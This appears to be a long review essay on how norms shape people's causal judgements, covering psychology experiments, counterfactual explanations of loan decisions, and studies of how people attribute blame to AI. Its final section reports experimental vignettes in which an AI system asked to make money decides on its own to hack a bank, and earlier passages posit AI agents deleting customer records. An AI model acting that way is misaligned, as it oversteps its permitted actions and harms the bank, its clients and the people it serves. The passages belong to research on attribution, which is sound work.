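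Justin Sytsma, Jonathan Livengood and David Rose think people are using the word "cause" correctly when norms affect their judgements. In ordinary speech, "he caused the accident" means something close to "he is responsible for it", and breaking a rule can make somebody responsible. On this view, only things that bear on responsibility should affect causal ratings. When Sytsma repeated Alicke's experiment, he found that participants also thought the man with the cocaine was a worse driver, which bears on his responsibility for a crash.

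Jana Samland and Michael Waldmann hold that "cause" is ambiguous. When asked whether the rollerblader caused the accident, some people take the question to be about what produced it, and others about whether he should be held accountable for it. On this view, the norm effect reflects how participants understood the question, not how they reason about causes.

Hitchcock, Knobe and Icard favour an account in which a broken rule leads people to imagine what would have happened if somebody had obeyed it. On this account, norms should affect causal judgements about anything that can depart from a norm, including a machine part, but only if the departure made a difference to the outcome.

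### Tools and balls

Machines offer a way to separate these accounts, because people do not usually blame them. Earlier work had found that when somebody does wrong with a tool, the wrongdoing affects causal judgements about the person but not about the tool. This seemed to support Samland and Waldmann's account, since a tool can't be held accountable. Kominsky and Phillips (2019), in *Immoral professors and malfunctioning tools*, defend the account based on alternatives. A misused tool may be working as it should, so nothing about it prompts people to imagine an alternative, whereas a malfunctioning tool does violate a norm. In their fourth experiment, some participants read about people acting immorally and others about objects malfunctioning, and both groups tended to name whatever had violated the norm as the cause.

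This agrees with the finding by Gill and colleagues that people judge a wire to be more of a cause when it is in the wrong place. Critics reply that a written story can make an object sound like an agent ("the machine refused to start"). Partly for this reason, *Norms Affect Prospective Causal Judgments* (Henne, O'Neill and colleagues, 2021) used videos instead. In the videos, two balls collided, and a paddle either moved to block the entrance of a forked tube or did not. The researchers told participants either that the balls were not supposed to collide or that the paddle was not supposed to do what it then did. Each video stopped before the ball reached a goal, and participants chose whether the collision, the paddle, the tube or some other event "will cause" it to get there.

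In the first experiment, with 275 participants, the odds that people would choose an event were about 14, 3 and 9 times as high in the three videos when the event broke the rule. A second experiment, with 359 people and four videos, gave similar results. A third showed that people also favour whichever event happened last, which may explain why the size of the effect varied between videos.

Henne and colleagues argue that a wish to blame cannot easily distort a judgement about an outcome that has not yet occurred. The timing may matter less than they suggest, because a question about what "will cause the ball to reach the goal" presupposes that it will. It seems more important that a ball reaching a goal harms nobody, so participants had little reason to blame anything.

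Their fourth experiment, with 211 people, directly tested the role of agency. Participants learned what was normal by watching five videos, in which either the balls never collided or the paddle always blocked the tube. Half saw balls with faces and read that people were controlling them, while the others read that the balls were mechanical objects. In the test video the balls collided and the paddle stayed still, and people again tended to choose whichever event was abnormal. The faces made the collision look more intentional but had no detectable effect on this choice.

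That result is not decisive, because the faces did not detectably make the ball seem more responsible either. Someone who thinks blame drives the effect would therefore not expect the faces to change it. When Henne and colleagues added participants' ratings of the ball's responsibility to the analysis, the norm effect was no longer significant. They report that it remained significant when they added ratings of the paddle instead, but the confidence intervals for those estimates include zero. The first three experiments and the malfunctioning tools are better evidence that the norm effect can arise when there is nobody to blame.

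### Rules that made no difference

Güver and Kneer looked at the opposite case, in which somebody breaks a rule unrelated to the harm. In one of their stories, Mark is smoking in the crowd at a music festival when Lauren, who runs the stage effects, launches coloured powder over the audience. Neither knows that the powder can burn. Mark's cigarette ignites it, and several people are injured. In one version, the festival forbids smoking. In another, it forbids going topless, and Mark has come in his underwear. In a third, the organisers have asked everyone to wear a green cap to break a world record, and Mark decides not to. A fourth mentions no rule.

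In another story, Mark leaves rubbish bags outside his building, and sparks from nearby construction work set them alight. Depending on the version, he breaks a rule against leaving things near the entrance, a rule that the bags must be blue, or a rule that residents must tie them with a special sailor's knot because many sailors live in the building.

Some participants read only one version. Others read the version without a rule next to a version with one, and rated both. The table shows how much each broken rule raised Mark's causal rating, in standard deviations.

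| Rule broken | One version read alone | Two versions side by side |
|---|---|---|
| No smoking | 1.01 | 0.70 |
| No going topless | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| Green caps | 0.45 | −0.04 |
| Nothing near the entrance | 1.85 | 0.79 |
| Blue bags | 1.08 | 0.40 |
| Sailor's knot | 0.89 | 0.13 |

So a man who breaks a rule to wear a green cap seems more of a cause of a fire, until people compare him with a man whom nobody asked to wear one. The two columns use slightly different scales, because the second divides by the spread of the differences between each person's two ratings, but the raw answers show the same pattern. When participants saw the two versions side by side, between 70 and just over 80 per cent of them gave Mark the same causal rating whether or not he had broken an irrelevant rule.

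The first column is hard to explain if "cause" means responsibility. Supporters of that view could say that a man who ignores one rule is probably careless in general, but breaking an irrelevant rule did not lead participants to think that Mark knew about the harm or wanted it. In two further experiments, with 960 and 680 people, participants judged whether he could have foreseen an accident. When they answered before learning that anyone was hurt, breaking an irrelevant rule made no detectable difference to how foreseeable they thought an accident was, yet it still raised his causal rating by between 0.57 and 0.81 standard deviations. When they answered afterwards, an accident seemed somewhat more foreseeable if he had broken an irrelevant rule, which Güver and Kneer attribute to hindsight.

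They conclude that the irrelevant rules affect causal ratings through blame. When they controlled for each participant's blame rating, the broken rule had no significant remaining effect on the causal rating. This fits Alicke's view, but the same correlations would appear if people first judged Mark to be the cause and then blamed him for it. The comparison between the columns is more persuasive, because it suggests that most people reject the influence of these rules when they reflect on it.

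Irrelevant rules are also a problem for the account based on alternatives, because the powder would still have caught fire if Mark had worn a green cap. Güver and Kneer acknowledge that they never asked participants whether obeying the rule would have helped. It might have helped in one of their stories, in which Mark shoots at a range that nobody may use without protective gloves and glasses, and his bullet hits a hiker who has tumbled down a hill. The bullet would still have hit her if he had put on the gloves, but he could also have obeyed the rule by not shooting. Somebody who imagined that alternative would have a reason to call him the cause, but this explanation doesn't work for the green caps.

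The effect of the rules against smoking and against blocking the entrance shrank when people saw two versions together, which suggests that blame inflates it, but most participants still rated the rule-breaker as more of a cause. Güver and Kneer leave open whether this remaining effect is a mistake. Some biases do survive reflection. For example, people go on preferring a policy described in terms of lives saved to the same policy described in terms of lives lost. But when a different group made the same kind of comparison for the caps, most of them discounted that rule, so it seems more likely that the people who compared the smoking cases meant what they said. Samland and Waldmann's explanation would require these people to have understood "caused" in two different ways, and it is hard to see why they would when a single question asked about both versions.

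### Lauren and the mainframe

Livengood and colleagues ran 17 studies using the case of a mainframe that crashes when two people log in at once. They wanted to know whether theories of actual causation satisfy what they call the folk attribution desideratum, which is that what a theory implies about particular cases should agree with ordinary people's judgements.

Company policy allowed Lauren to log in but forbade Jane from doing so. On natural assumptions, Halpern and Hitchcock's theory counts both as causes of the crash. Nothing in the story suggests that it would be abnormal for Lauren not to log in, so the theory accepts the world in which she doesn't as a witness to her being a cause. But 72 participants gave Lauren an average rating of 2.42 on the seven-point scale and Jane 5.21, so they tended to deny that Lauren caused the crash at all.

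A defender could adjust the ranking so that logging in is the normal thing for Lauren to do, which disqualifies her witness. This implies that Jane's breach lowers Lauren's rating. Livengood and colleagues tested this by removing the policy from the story. If the defender was right, people would now call both women causes. Instead, both women's ratings averaged 2.70. The policy had raised Jane's rating and left Lauren's almost unchanged. This result also counts against supersession, the tendency for one person's breach to make another person seem less of a cause, which appeared in the pen story.

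Halpern and Hitchcock expect people to be reluctant to name a cause that has an equal rival, which might explain the two low ratings. But Lauren had no rival in the last study, where the mainframe crashes whenever anyone logs in and she is the only person who does. Her average rating was again 2.70, and it rose to 5.56 when the same participants learned that policy forbade her to log in. Her login was both necessary and sufficient for the crash, so the two measures of causal strength give it a score of 1 with or without the policy.

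Adding the mainframe's fault to the model as a second, abnormal factor could save the measures, because it would lower Lauren's score. But then how often she logs in should also matter. Livengood and colleagues told some participants that Lauren or her co-workers usually logged in and others that they rarely did, and found no relevant difference.

Wording did make a difference. Another group rated the sentence "the system crashed because Lauren logged in" at 4.03. They were more willing to accept that the crash depended on her than others were to say that she "caused" it, probably because "caused", applied to a person, sounds like an accusation. That favours the accounts on which the word can express a judgement of responsibility or accountability. Livengood and colleagues also tried to rule out a wish to blame by asking about each woman's action instead of the woman herself. The ratings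 hardly changed, but this was a weak test because people also blame one another for actions.

None of the four explanations fits all these results. Blame and accountability do not explain the results for the balls and the broken tools, and imagined alternatives do not explain those for the green caps or Lauren's low rating when she logged in alone. The norm effect probably has several sources. Imagined alternatives may account for most of the effect for machine parts, and may contribute to judgements about people, as the double-prevention experiments suggest. When a person breaks a rule, responsibility and blame seem to add to the rating, and some of what blame adds is an error by participants' own standards.

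### The case for treating all factors alike

An effect with mixed origins might still be useful. The philosophers who deny this are often called egalitarians, because they think a theory of causation should give equal status to everything an outcome depended on. Mill and Lewis held this view, as has Ned Hall more recently. They argue that whether a fire depended on the dry leaves is a fact about the world, whereas our habit of naming the lightning rather than the leaves reflects our interests. Someone designing a program to report what happened might reasonably want it to include only the facts.

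Woodward (2025), in *What Explains Causal Selection?*, separates two claims in Lewis's position. The first is that there is a notion of cause that doesn't depend on how people select among factors, and the second is that selection is too unsystematic to be worth studying. Woodward thinks the experiments have shown that the second claim is at least an exaggeration, since the effects of norms follow regular patterns.

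Woodward calls the first claim half right. Researchers who study selection already assume it in part, because they start from a set of factors that all made a difference and then ask which ones people pick. Some causal judgements also seem unaffected by norms. If Suzy's rock shatters a bottle just before Billy's would have, Suzy's throw is the cause, regardless of how often either of them throws rocks or who had permission. Whether a poison killed a particular person does not depend on how many other people take it. But Woodward denies that a single egalitarian concept underlies all such judgements. A scientist may want to know a drug's total effect or its effect through one pathway, and these are different causal questions with different answers.

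Bebb and Helen Beebee have raised the worry that causation may not be an objective relation. People say that some plants died because Jack, the gardener, failed to water them, but not because the Queen failed to. If both statements are correct, our concept of causation seems to depend on human rules about who should water what. Woodward replies that this puts the objectivity of causation in doubt only if people have a single concept of causation. If selecting a cause answers just one of many kinds of question about causation, norms can influence that answer without influencing the others.

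Woodward also expects that people who select one factor will usually agree that the others were causes too, though weaker ones. The mainframe studies are evidence against this, at least for the word "caused", because participants tended to deny that Lauren caused the crash. A program that reported only what people call causes would therefore leave out events that an investigator needs to know about.

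### The argument from correction

*Cause and Norm* begins by asking what purpose the concept of an actual cause serves. Hitchcock and Knobe's answer can be set out in steps:

1. Prediction and rational deliberation do not require the concept. To work out what will happen, or what would happen if she acted differently, a person needs only to know how things depend on one another.
2. When something has gone wrong, people also want to know what to change. The outcome depended on many factors, and most are poor things to change.
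3. Abnormal factors are usually better targets. The professor should have left the pens alone anyway, whereas stopping the assistant would take away something she is allowed to have.
4. Causal judgements tend to pick out abnormal factors.
5. The concept of an actual cause is therefore useful because it directs people to what they should correct.

The first two steps are plausible, and the experiments broadly support the fourth for outcomes that needed several factors. The argument depends on the third step, which we can check for statistical norms with some arithmetic. Suppose an outcome needs two independent events, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Preventing either event prevents the outcome, so rarity alone gives no reason to target the rarer one. Rarity does give a reason if the aim is to produce the outcome, because ensuring the rare event raises the outcome's probability from 0.16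 to 0.8, while ensuring the common one raises it only to 0.2.

If either event is enough for the outcome, preventing the common one is more effective. It cuts the outcome's probability from 0.84 to 0.2, whereas preventing the rare one cuts it only to 0.8. This matches abnormal deflation, in which people favour the more normal of two sufficient causes. So for frequencies, people's preferences often coincide with the most effective intervention. But in the case that concerns accident investigators most, where a harm needed several events, preventing any one of them would be equally effective.

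Prescriptive norms supply the missing reason in that case because they show which change would be legitimate. But they cause trouble when either act alone was enough, as with the two AI agents that each wiped the database. Deflation then makes the agent that the company has more reason to correct seem less of a cause.

The mainframe is another exception. Livengood and colleagues asked 47 people only whether the mainframe caused the crash, and the average rating was 3.17, on the side of disagreement. A similar group gave an average of 4.85 when the story had no login policy. In both versions, replacing the mainframe would have prevented the crash, and it would have kept preventing crashes however badly employees followed the rules. The policy drew attention to Jane and away from the mainframe, which was arguably the better thing to fix.

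Woodward takes a similar view of the argument's scope. He considers several possible functions of causal selection. It might convey which interventions would work best, or combine necessity with sufficiency as Icard and Knobe's measure does. It might also identify causes that would bring about the outcome across a range of circumstances, or serve what he calls causal attribution, which concerns populations rather than single events. He finds that combining necessity with sufficiency fits much of the evidence but not all, and that conveying the best intervention fits better in at least one case. He also thinks people sometimes select causes they should not, given their goals, and fail to select ones they should.

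That last point matters more to a designer than which function is right. If the goal is to find the best thing to change, a program that has the equations can calculate and compare what each intervention would achieve and require, so it does not need to copy a human habit that reaches the same answer only some of the time.

### Three choices for a designer

Suppose again that company policy forbade the engineer to give the AI agent the password it used to delete the customer records. A designer can make the program name the engineer as the cause, as people probably would. The program could instead ignore the policy and list the sharing of the password, the agent's command and the skipped backup as causes, without distinguishing between them. Or it could list all three and state separately which of them broke a rule.

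The case for reproducing the norm effect is strongest if Sytsma, Livengood and Rose are right. On their account, a manager who asks who caused the loss is asking who was responsible, so a program that ignored the policy would misunderstand her. The account based on alternatives supports reproducing the effect less strongly, because it needs the argument from correction to show that the alternatives people imagine are the useful ones. On either account, the designer should copy the judgements people make when they compare cases, not their judgements of single cases, or the program will also learn to judge people worse for wearing green caps.

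A program that predicts human verdicts is an exception, because it has to reproduce people's errors too. Güver and Kneer point out that juries decide questions of causation in Britain and the United States, and that senior judges in both countries have told courts to rely on the ordinary understanding of "cause". A lawyer trying to predict a jury's verdict needs a model that includes the whole effect of norms, but the same model would be poorly suited to advising the jury.

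Alicke's view supports removing the effect. If "cause" is a descriptive word and blame distorts its use, the program should report only what the outcome depended on. Egalitarians would agree, whatever they thought about blame. But nothing in the equations limits the list to three events. The loss also depended on every employee who could have copied the records and didn't, just as the patient's death in Fearnley's example depended on the hospital porter. A long list made without norms is accurate but hard to use, and readers are likely to apply their own norms when choosing from it.

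Samland and Waldmann's explanation most directly supports reporting causal dependences and breaches of norms separately. If one word covers two questions, the program should answer both and label the answers. Woodward's view that selection is only one kind of causal judgement also supports separate reports. They are also the safest choice while the explanations remain in dispute, because a reader can combine the dependences and breaches into a single verdict but can't recover them from the verdict alone.

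Separate reports can still mislead. If the agent also left a required ticket number off its command, mentioning this may turn readers against it, just as the missing cap turned participants against Mark. The program can check whether a breach mattered by recalculating the outcome with the rule obeyed. If the engineer had obeyed the rule, the agent would have had no password and could not have deleted the records, so that breach mattered. Adding the ticket number would not have prevented the deletion. But if the rule forbids any deletion without a number, the agent could also have obeyed it by deleting nothing, which would have saved the records. The equations do not determine which of these counts as obeying the rule, so the report has to state which one the program used.

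## How should norms guide an algorithm that explains a decision?

People want to know why a program turned them down, for a loan for example, even when nothing has visibly gone wrong. One common answer is a counterfactual explanation, a description of how the application would have had to differ for the program to approve it. There are usually many such differences, so the explanation algorithm has to choose among them, much as an investigator chooses among causes.

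### The smallest change that reverses a decision

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed that organisations give these explanations for automated decisions. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused her because she earned £30,000, and that it would have lent to her if she had earned £45,000. The bank doesn't have to describe how its program works inside, which may involve millions of variables. They want explanations to help people understand a decision, to give them grounds to contest it, and to tell them what to change to get a different result. Ideally, they say, an explanation changes as little as possible. An algorithm can find one as follows:

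1. Take the applicant's details, x, and choose the decision she wanted, y′.
2. Run the program, f, on altered versions of her details, and keep each version x′ for which f(x′) = y′.
3. Measure the distance d(x, x′) between each of these and her real details.
4. Report the version with the smallest distance.

The altered application resembles a witness in a causal model, since the application is not refused in that alternative. But Halpern and Hitchcock require a witness to be at least as normal as what happened, whereas this algorithm searches for the alternative closest to what happened. The algorithm also changes only the program's input. As Wachter and colleagues point out, such an explanation requires no knowledge of causes in the outside world. If a man trusted a woman only because she is a Capricorn, her star sign would explain his trust even though it has no bearing on her honesty.

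Suppose a bank's program adds an applicant's income and savings in thousands of pounds, subtracts 10 if her record shows a default on an earlier loan, and approves the new loan if the total is at least 40. Ruth earns £36,000, about the average for applicants, and has savings of £4,000. Her record shows a default, so her total is 36 + 4 − 10 = 30 and the program refuses her. But the default belongs to another customer. An employee broke the bank's rules by entering it on Ruth's record without checking the customer's identity.

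To compare a change in pounds with the removal of a default, the algorithm needs a common unit. A common method is to divide each change by the feature's standard deviation, which measures how much the feature varies among applicants. Suppose this is £20,000 for income and £8,000 for savings. If one applicant in ten has a default, the standard deviation for defaults is √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3.

| Change that would get Ruth the loan | Size of change | Standard deviation | Distance |
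|---|---|---|---|
| Income of £46,000 | £10,000 | £20,000 | 0.5 |
| Savings of £14,000 | £10,000 | £8,000 | 1.25 |
| No default on record | 1 | 0.3 | 3.3 |

The algorithm therefore tells Ruth that she would have got the loan if she had earned £46,000. This is true, and it may help her to qualify next time, but it gives her no grounds to contest a decision that rested on the bank's mistake. The method of measuring distance contributes to the problem, because the rarer defaults are, the less they vary, and the further away a clean record seems. If only one applicant in a hundred had a default, removing it would count as a change of about 10 instead of 3.3.

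Wachter and colleagues anticipate part of this difficulty. They say several different counterfactuals will often be more informative than the nearest one, and that the right measure of distance depends on the case, including on what the person can change and what the law or ethics requires. They leave the choice of measure to later work.

### Why people would name the default

Most people would probably choose differently, because they tend to imagine something more normal in place of what happened, as Kahneman and Miller observed. Their norm theory adds that people judge how normal something is by comparing it with similar cases they remember or imagine, often only after it has happened. Ruth's income is ordinary, so nothing prompts people to imagine a higher one, but the default stands out.

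*Explaining by Removing* (2020) connects norm theory with methods that explain a decision by removing one feature at a time. To remove a feature, these methods replace its value with many values drawn from some distribution and average the program's output. If we draw from all the bank's applicants, removing Ruth's default leads to approval 90% of the time, because 90% of applicants have no default. If 30% of applicants earn at least £46,000, removing her income leads to approval 30% of the time. By this measure the default mattered more, which is also what most people would say.

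However, the result depends on whom we compare Ruth with, and *Explaining by Removing* notes that norm theory does not prescribe a particular distribution. The theory describes how people think, and people with different experience have different ideas of what is normal. Suppose Ruth's branch has wrongly recorded defaults against 80% of its customers. If we draw comparison customers only from that branch, removing her default leads to approval 20% of the time, and her income now seems to matter more.

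Researchers who study explanation in AI often treat abnormality as a reason to cite one cause rather than another. Tim Miller's survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes a model by the psychologists Denis Hilton and Ben Slugoski, who took the idea from the legal theorists Hart and Honoré. When asked why the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, people prefer to cite its faulty seals rather than the oxygen in the atmosphere, because oxygen is present at every shuttle launch and most launches have sound seals. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) adds that an event can also be abnormal because it breaches an ethical or social norm, as the employee's failure to check the customer's identity would.

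Programmers can easily lose this idea when turning it into software. *From Feature Importance to Natural Language Explanations Using LLMs with RAG* (2024) equates abnormal events with deviant or high values of feature importance, a score for how much a feature affects a program's output. But a feature can be important without being abnormal. Income makes up most of Ruth's total, so it would get a high score on many measures of importance even if her income is ordinary.

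### When either reason would have been enough

An algorithm that always named the most abnormal feature would not match human explanations either. In a paper for the Cognitive Science Society's 2025 conference, Ozdemir and Walker asked 179 adults and 96 children aged five to seven to explain simple events. In the first experiment, participants learned how reliably various stars spun, then saw two of them on a music box. A big box played only if both stars spun, and a small box played if at least one did. Participants had to say which star explained why the music had or had not played.

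When the outcome needed both events, 78%, 67% and 71% of adults in three experiments chose the less expected event, although the 67% was not significantly above chance. When either event was enough, 79%, 86% and 79% chose the more expected one. This reversal parallels abnormal deflation in ratings of causal strength.

In the first two experiments, 61 of 64 children chose the more expected event as the cause, whether the box needed both events or only one. The third experiment used fans that pushed balls towards a goal, so that children could see how the causes worked. In that experiment, 43% chose the less expected event when the outcome needed both, compared with 6% when either was enough. Many children first answered "both", and the experimenters then pressed them to pick one. A program that explains decisions does not have to pick only one cause.

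The same box could have either structure, depending on what participants had to explain. The big box needed both stars to play, so one idle star was enough to keep it silent. Loan decisions can work in the same way. If a bank lends only to people who have both a clean record and a steady job, lacking either is enough for a refusal. These experiments suggest that people would explain the refusal of an applicant who lacks both by the more common of the two failings. The nearest counterfactual has to change both, because changing only one would not get her the loan. Ruth's case is different because her refusal required both a default and an income below £46,000.

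### What listeners infer from an explanation

People learn more from an explanation than its literal content. *Inference From Explanation*, by Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg, gives the example of Suzy, who must pass both physiology and anatomy to get into medical school and knows only one subject well. She says she got in because she passed anatomy. Listeners tend to conclude that anatomy was the subject she was likely to fail.

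Kirfel and colleagues tested such inferences with animations. In some, two balls had to get past barriers, one of which usually let balls through while the other usually blocked them. Others showed Kominsky and colleagues' story of the motion detector, in which one of two people enters a room without permission. The 154 participants in the first experiment knew whether the outcome needed both events or only one. They then read an explanation that cited one of the events, and rated that event from normal (0) to abnormal (100). The average rating was 85 when the outcome needed both events and 41 when either was enough.

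In the second experiment, 143 participants knew which event was abnormal and had to infer whether the outcome had needed both events (100) or only one (0). The average was 74 if Ben had cited the abnormal event and 27 if he had cited the normal one. Participants' own choices of explanation predict these answers well. They had chosen the abnormal event 87% of the time when the outcome needed both and 33% of the time when either was enough. If the two structures are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the outcome needed both, once a speaker has cited the abnormal event:

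0.87 / (0.87 + 0.33) = 0.725

An algorithm that picks the nearest change does not follow this pattern. If it cites the abnormal event equally often under both structures, its choice carries no information about the structure, and the right answer is 0.5. A listener who interprets the algorithm as she would a person will still answer about 0.725. Similarly, if the bank tells Ruth that her income was the reason, she may wrongly infer that she earns unusually little for an applicant.

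This gives a designer a reason to follow human habits of selection even if they are partly a bias. Kirfel and colleagues observe that the opposite habits would convey just as much if speakers and listeners shared them. But if users expect the usual habits, a program that follows different ones will mislead them. However, only 80 of the 143 participants followed the usual pattern, choosing the abnormal event when the outcome needed both events and the normal one when either was enough. Another 44 chose the abnormal event in both cases. The study also presented Ben as another participant, so the experiments don't show whether people draw the same inferences from software.

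Listeners also draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves out. In the formal model in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025), a speaker chooses the explanation that will most help the listener to act, and the listener takes this into account. For example, Bob arrives late to meet Charlie, whose birthday he forgot the week before, and finds Charlie cross. When Bob asks why, Alice says it is because he was late. Bob already knew that his lateness was a cause, but he can now infer that the birthday was not, since Alice would otherwise have mentioned it. Similarly, if the bank cites only Ruth's income, she may conclude that nothing else on her record counted against her. This mistake would be more harmful than the one about her income, because she would have no reason to ask to see the record.

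The model also implies the reversal that Ozdemir and Walker found. If Alice doesn't know why Bob wants an explanation, she should cite the cause that would make a difference in the widest range of circumstances. For example, if a house fire needed both a thatched roof and a drought, and droughts are more common than thatched roofs, she should cite the roof. If either alone would have been enough, she should cite the drought.

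If Alice knows what Bob has to decide, however, she should choose the explanation that helps him decide, regardless of what is normal. Harding and colleagues treat normality as a guide for speakers who don't know the listener's purpose. A bank can often find out that purpose. Ruth needs to know about the default if she is deciding whether to appeal, and the income threshold might matter if she is deciding whether to look for a better-paid job. Under the model, speakers should also prefer to tell listeners what they don't already know. Ruth knows what she earns but not what the bank's employee entered on her record. Since adding a sentence takes the bank very little effort, it should give her both explanations.

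### Who decides which alternatives count

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, object that the whole approach relies on a vague notion of similarity. People can order possible worlds by similarity in different ways, and a counterfactual may be true on one ordering and false on another. For instance, it seems true that if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust. But a world in which the button failed to work would be much more similar to ours than one with a nuclear holocaust. They conclude that choosing an ordering involves value judgements, which designers should state openly.

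Ruth's case supports them. The pay rise is nearest only because we divided each change by its standard deviation. If we counted correcting the bank's own error as no change, because her record should have been clean, the clean record would be nearest. Nothing in the lending program determines which measure is right.

Kasirzadeh and Smart are most concerned about social categories. In their example, a program refuses a mortgage to Nora, who is Latina and earns $40,000. One explanation is that she would have got the loan if she had earned $60,000, and another is that she would have got it if she had not been Latina. To make sense of the second, we have to imagine Nora with a different race and everything else unchanged. They argue that this treats race as a detachable biological trait, a view that many scholars reject. If race is a product of history and power, it is unclear what about Nora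 would stay the same if her race changed. They recommend that designers say what they take race to be, whom they consulted, how they define similarity, and whether their choices could do harm.

The objection is stronger for some questions than for others. If the application form has a field for ethnicity, the bank can change that field and run the program again to get a definite answer about whether the field affected the decision. A bank that must not use ethnicity should want to know this. But even if the decision stays the same, ethnicity may still have had an influence, because Nora's income may itself reflect discrimination. To find out whether ethnicity had any influence, the designer has to choose which facts about Nora to hold fixed, and the program does not determine that choice.

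### Changes that are likely and changes that are required

Recent methods restrict the search to realistic alternatives, and most define realism by what is common in the data. *An Explainable Gaussian Process Auto-encoder for Tabular Data* (2025) introduces a density estimator, which measures approximately how common records of a given kind are, and uses it to find counterfactuals that resemble real records. *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* (2026) likewise favours steering explanations away from regions with few records, so that they depend less on extreme or unlikely combinations. *PAR* (2026) criticises an earlier method for requiring only that an alternative lie within the outer boundary of the data. Some regions inside that boundary are nearly empty, so such an alternative can still be very unusual.

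A density requirement would help Ruth, but for the wrong reason, because it depends on how common a record is and takes no account of the bank's obligation to check. If incomes of £36,000 and £46,000 are equally common and defaults are unrelated to income, then among all applicants, records like hers but without the default are nine times as common as records with the default and the higher income. A strict enough requirement would therefore rule out the pay rise and leave the clean record. But at the branch that wrongly records defaults against 80% of its customers, records with the default are four times as common as those without it, so the same requirement would favour the pay rise.

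Two other methods use explicit rules. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) argues that methods based only on density and data give experts no way to add their own constraints. *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints* (2026) uses rules that forbid certain combinations of values, such as an applicant aged 20 with 15 years of employment. It reports experiments confirming that a statistically plausible record can still violate such rules.

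These rules are closer to prescriptive norms, because they exclude a record no matter how common it is. But they concern whether a record is valid, and usually not whether anyone behaved properly. Ruth's record is valid, since a customer with her income and savings could have a default.

The same kind of rule could express the bank's obligation. If the data included a field for identity checks, a constraint could exclude any record with a default but no check, including the alternative in which Ruth earns £46,000 and the unchecked default remains. But an algorithm that changes each field separately could satisfy the constraint by marking the check as done, keeping the default and raising her income. To prevent this, the designer also needs a causal equation under which a check would have kept the default off Ruth's record.

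## Do people judge AI systems by the norms they apply to human beings?

Nearly all the norms discussed so far apply either to people, such as the bank employee who should have checked a customer's identity, or to simple mechanisms, such as a wire that should not touch a battery. An AI agent that works out how to carry out a task has something in common with both. We therefore can't tell from experiments about professors and wires which norms people would apply to such an agent, or how much they would consider it a cause of what happened if it broke one.

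### An AI system that hacks a bank

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five experiments on this question with participants from the UK and the US. In the first, 50 people read about Henry Brown, who asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly". The system decides that the best way is to hack into accounts at Zonda National Bank, and the bank and its clients lose millions of dollars. Participants rated how far each party caused the loss on a scale from 0 to 100, giving the AI an average of 80.4 and Brown 42.2. They also blamed the AI more (78.4 against 45.0) and thought it better able to foresee the outcome (67.9 against 38.1).

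This may be the familiar norm effect, since the AI broke the law and Brown did not, but the AI also acted later in the chain of events, and it alone chose to take other people's money. Of the explanations participants gave for their ratings, 18% mentioned a norm violation, 26% intention or foreseeability, 20% autonomy and 6% capability. These figures don't show that norms mattered less, because someone who wrote that the AI chose to rob a bank may have thought it too obvious to add that robbing banks is wrong.

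### Choosing the crime and carrying it out

The second experiment varied how much the AI chose for itself. Brown either ordered it to hack the bank, asked it only for money, or mentioned that he wanted to fund a political campaign. In the last case, the AI then sought money to gain influence. In the third experiment, an AI gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking. The table shows the average causal ratings.

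| What happened | Participants | Brown | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown orders the hack, and the AI carries it out | 54 | 82 | 62 |
| Brown asks for money, and the AI chooses to hack | 56 | 51 | 80 |
| The AI chooses both the aim and the hack | 52 | 48 | 78 |
| The AI orders the hack, and Brown carries it out | 78 | 84 | 56 |
| The AI asks for money, and Brown chooses to hack | 82 | 93 | 27 |

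Carro and Lagnado think autonomy explains why Brown got a higher rating than the AI in the first row. Closeness to the outcome can't explain it, because the AI acted last, and the law alone can't either, because both of them broke it. They cite earlier work by Vanessa Cheung and colleagues, in which one person told another to do something wrong and participants generally saw the one who did it as the greater cause. A person can refuse such an order, whereas participants may have seen the AI as a tool under Brown's control. However, the story calls Brown "a malicious user" in this version and simply "a user" in the next two, which could have raised his rating by itself.

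Autonomy explains the third row less well. An AI that picks its own aim is far more autonomous than one that picks only the means, yet the ratings hardly change. The norm effect predicts this result, because in both versions only the AI decided to break the law. It can also explain why the AI's rating rises from 62 in the first row to 80 in the second. In the first row Brown breaks the law too, and one party's breach tends to make the other party seem less of a cause.

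To separate the effect of norms from that of autonomy, an experiment would have to keep the events the same and change only whether the hacking was allowed, for example by having the bank hire Brown to test its security. Carro and Lagnado point out that a person might give an instruction to hack as part of a test, but none of their stories includes this. We can therefore learn a good deal from their results about how ratings depend on who chose an illegal act, but little about how much its illegality contributes.

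The table also shows that the person's rating was 13 to 26 points higher than the AI's in each of the four roles. For carrying out an order to hack, Brown got 84 and the AI 62, and for giving that order he got 82 and the AI 56. The law and the position in the chain were the same for both, so neither explains the gap. Some of the gap may come from the stories, since the AI that gives the instructions wants to launch its own political campaign, which participants may have found hard to take seriously. The comparison also uses two separately recruited groups.

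### Adding a developer and dividing the system

The fourth experiment added the company that developed the AI. In one version, with 81 participants, Brown ordered the hack. The developer had learned from security tests that the system could suggest ways to attack banks, but released it anyway to stay ahead of competitors. The average causal rating was 86 for Brown, 78 for the developer and 54 for the AI. In the other version, with 78 participants, Brown asked only for money and the developer had not tested the system properly. The average ratings were 82 for the developer, 73 for the AI and 38 for Brown.

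The developer's ratings are high for a party so indirectly involved in the hack, plausibly because it breached testing standards. But no version of the scenario had a careful developer, so people may simply hold developers responsible for whatever their systems do.

Carro and Lagnado conclude that the developer's presence made Brown seem less of a cause, but the evidence for this is weak. They compare his rating in the fourth experiment with the 51 he got for the same request in the second, where the story also mentioned his political campaign. The fourth story did not. In the first experiment, which had neither the campaign nor a developer, Brown got 42, only 4 points more than he got with a developer present. The fourth story also says that Brown went grocery shopping and left the AI unsupervised, although the developer expected users to watch it. This didn't noticeably raise his rating,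 perhaps because people give little weight to a duty announced by a negligent developer.

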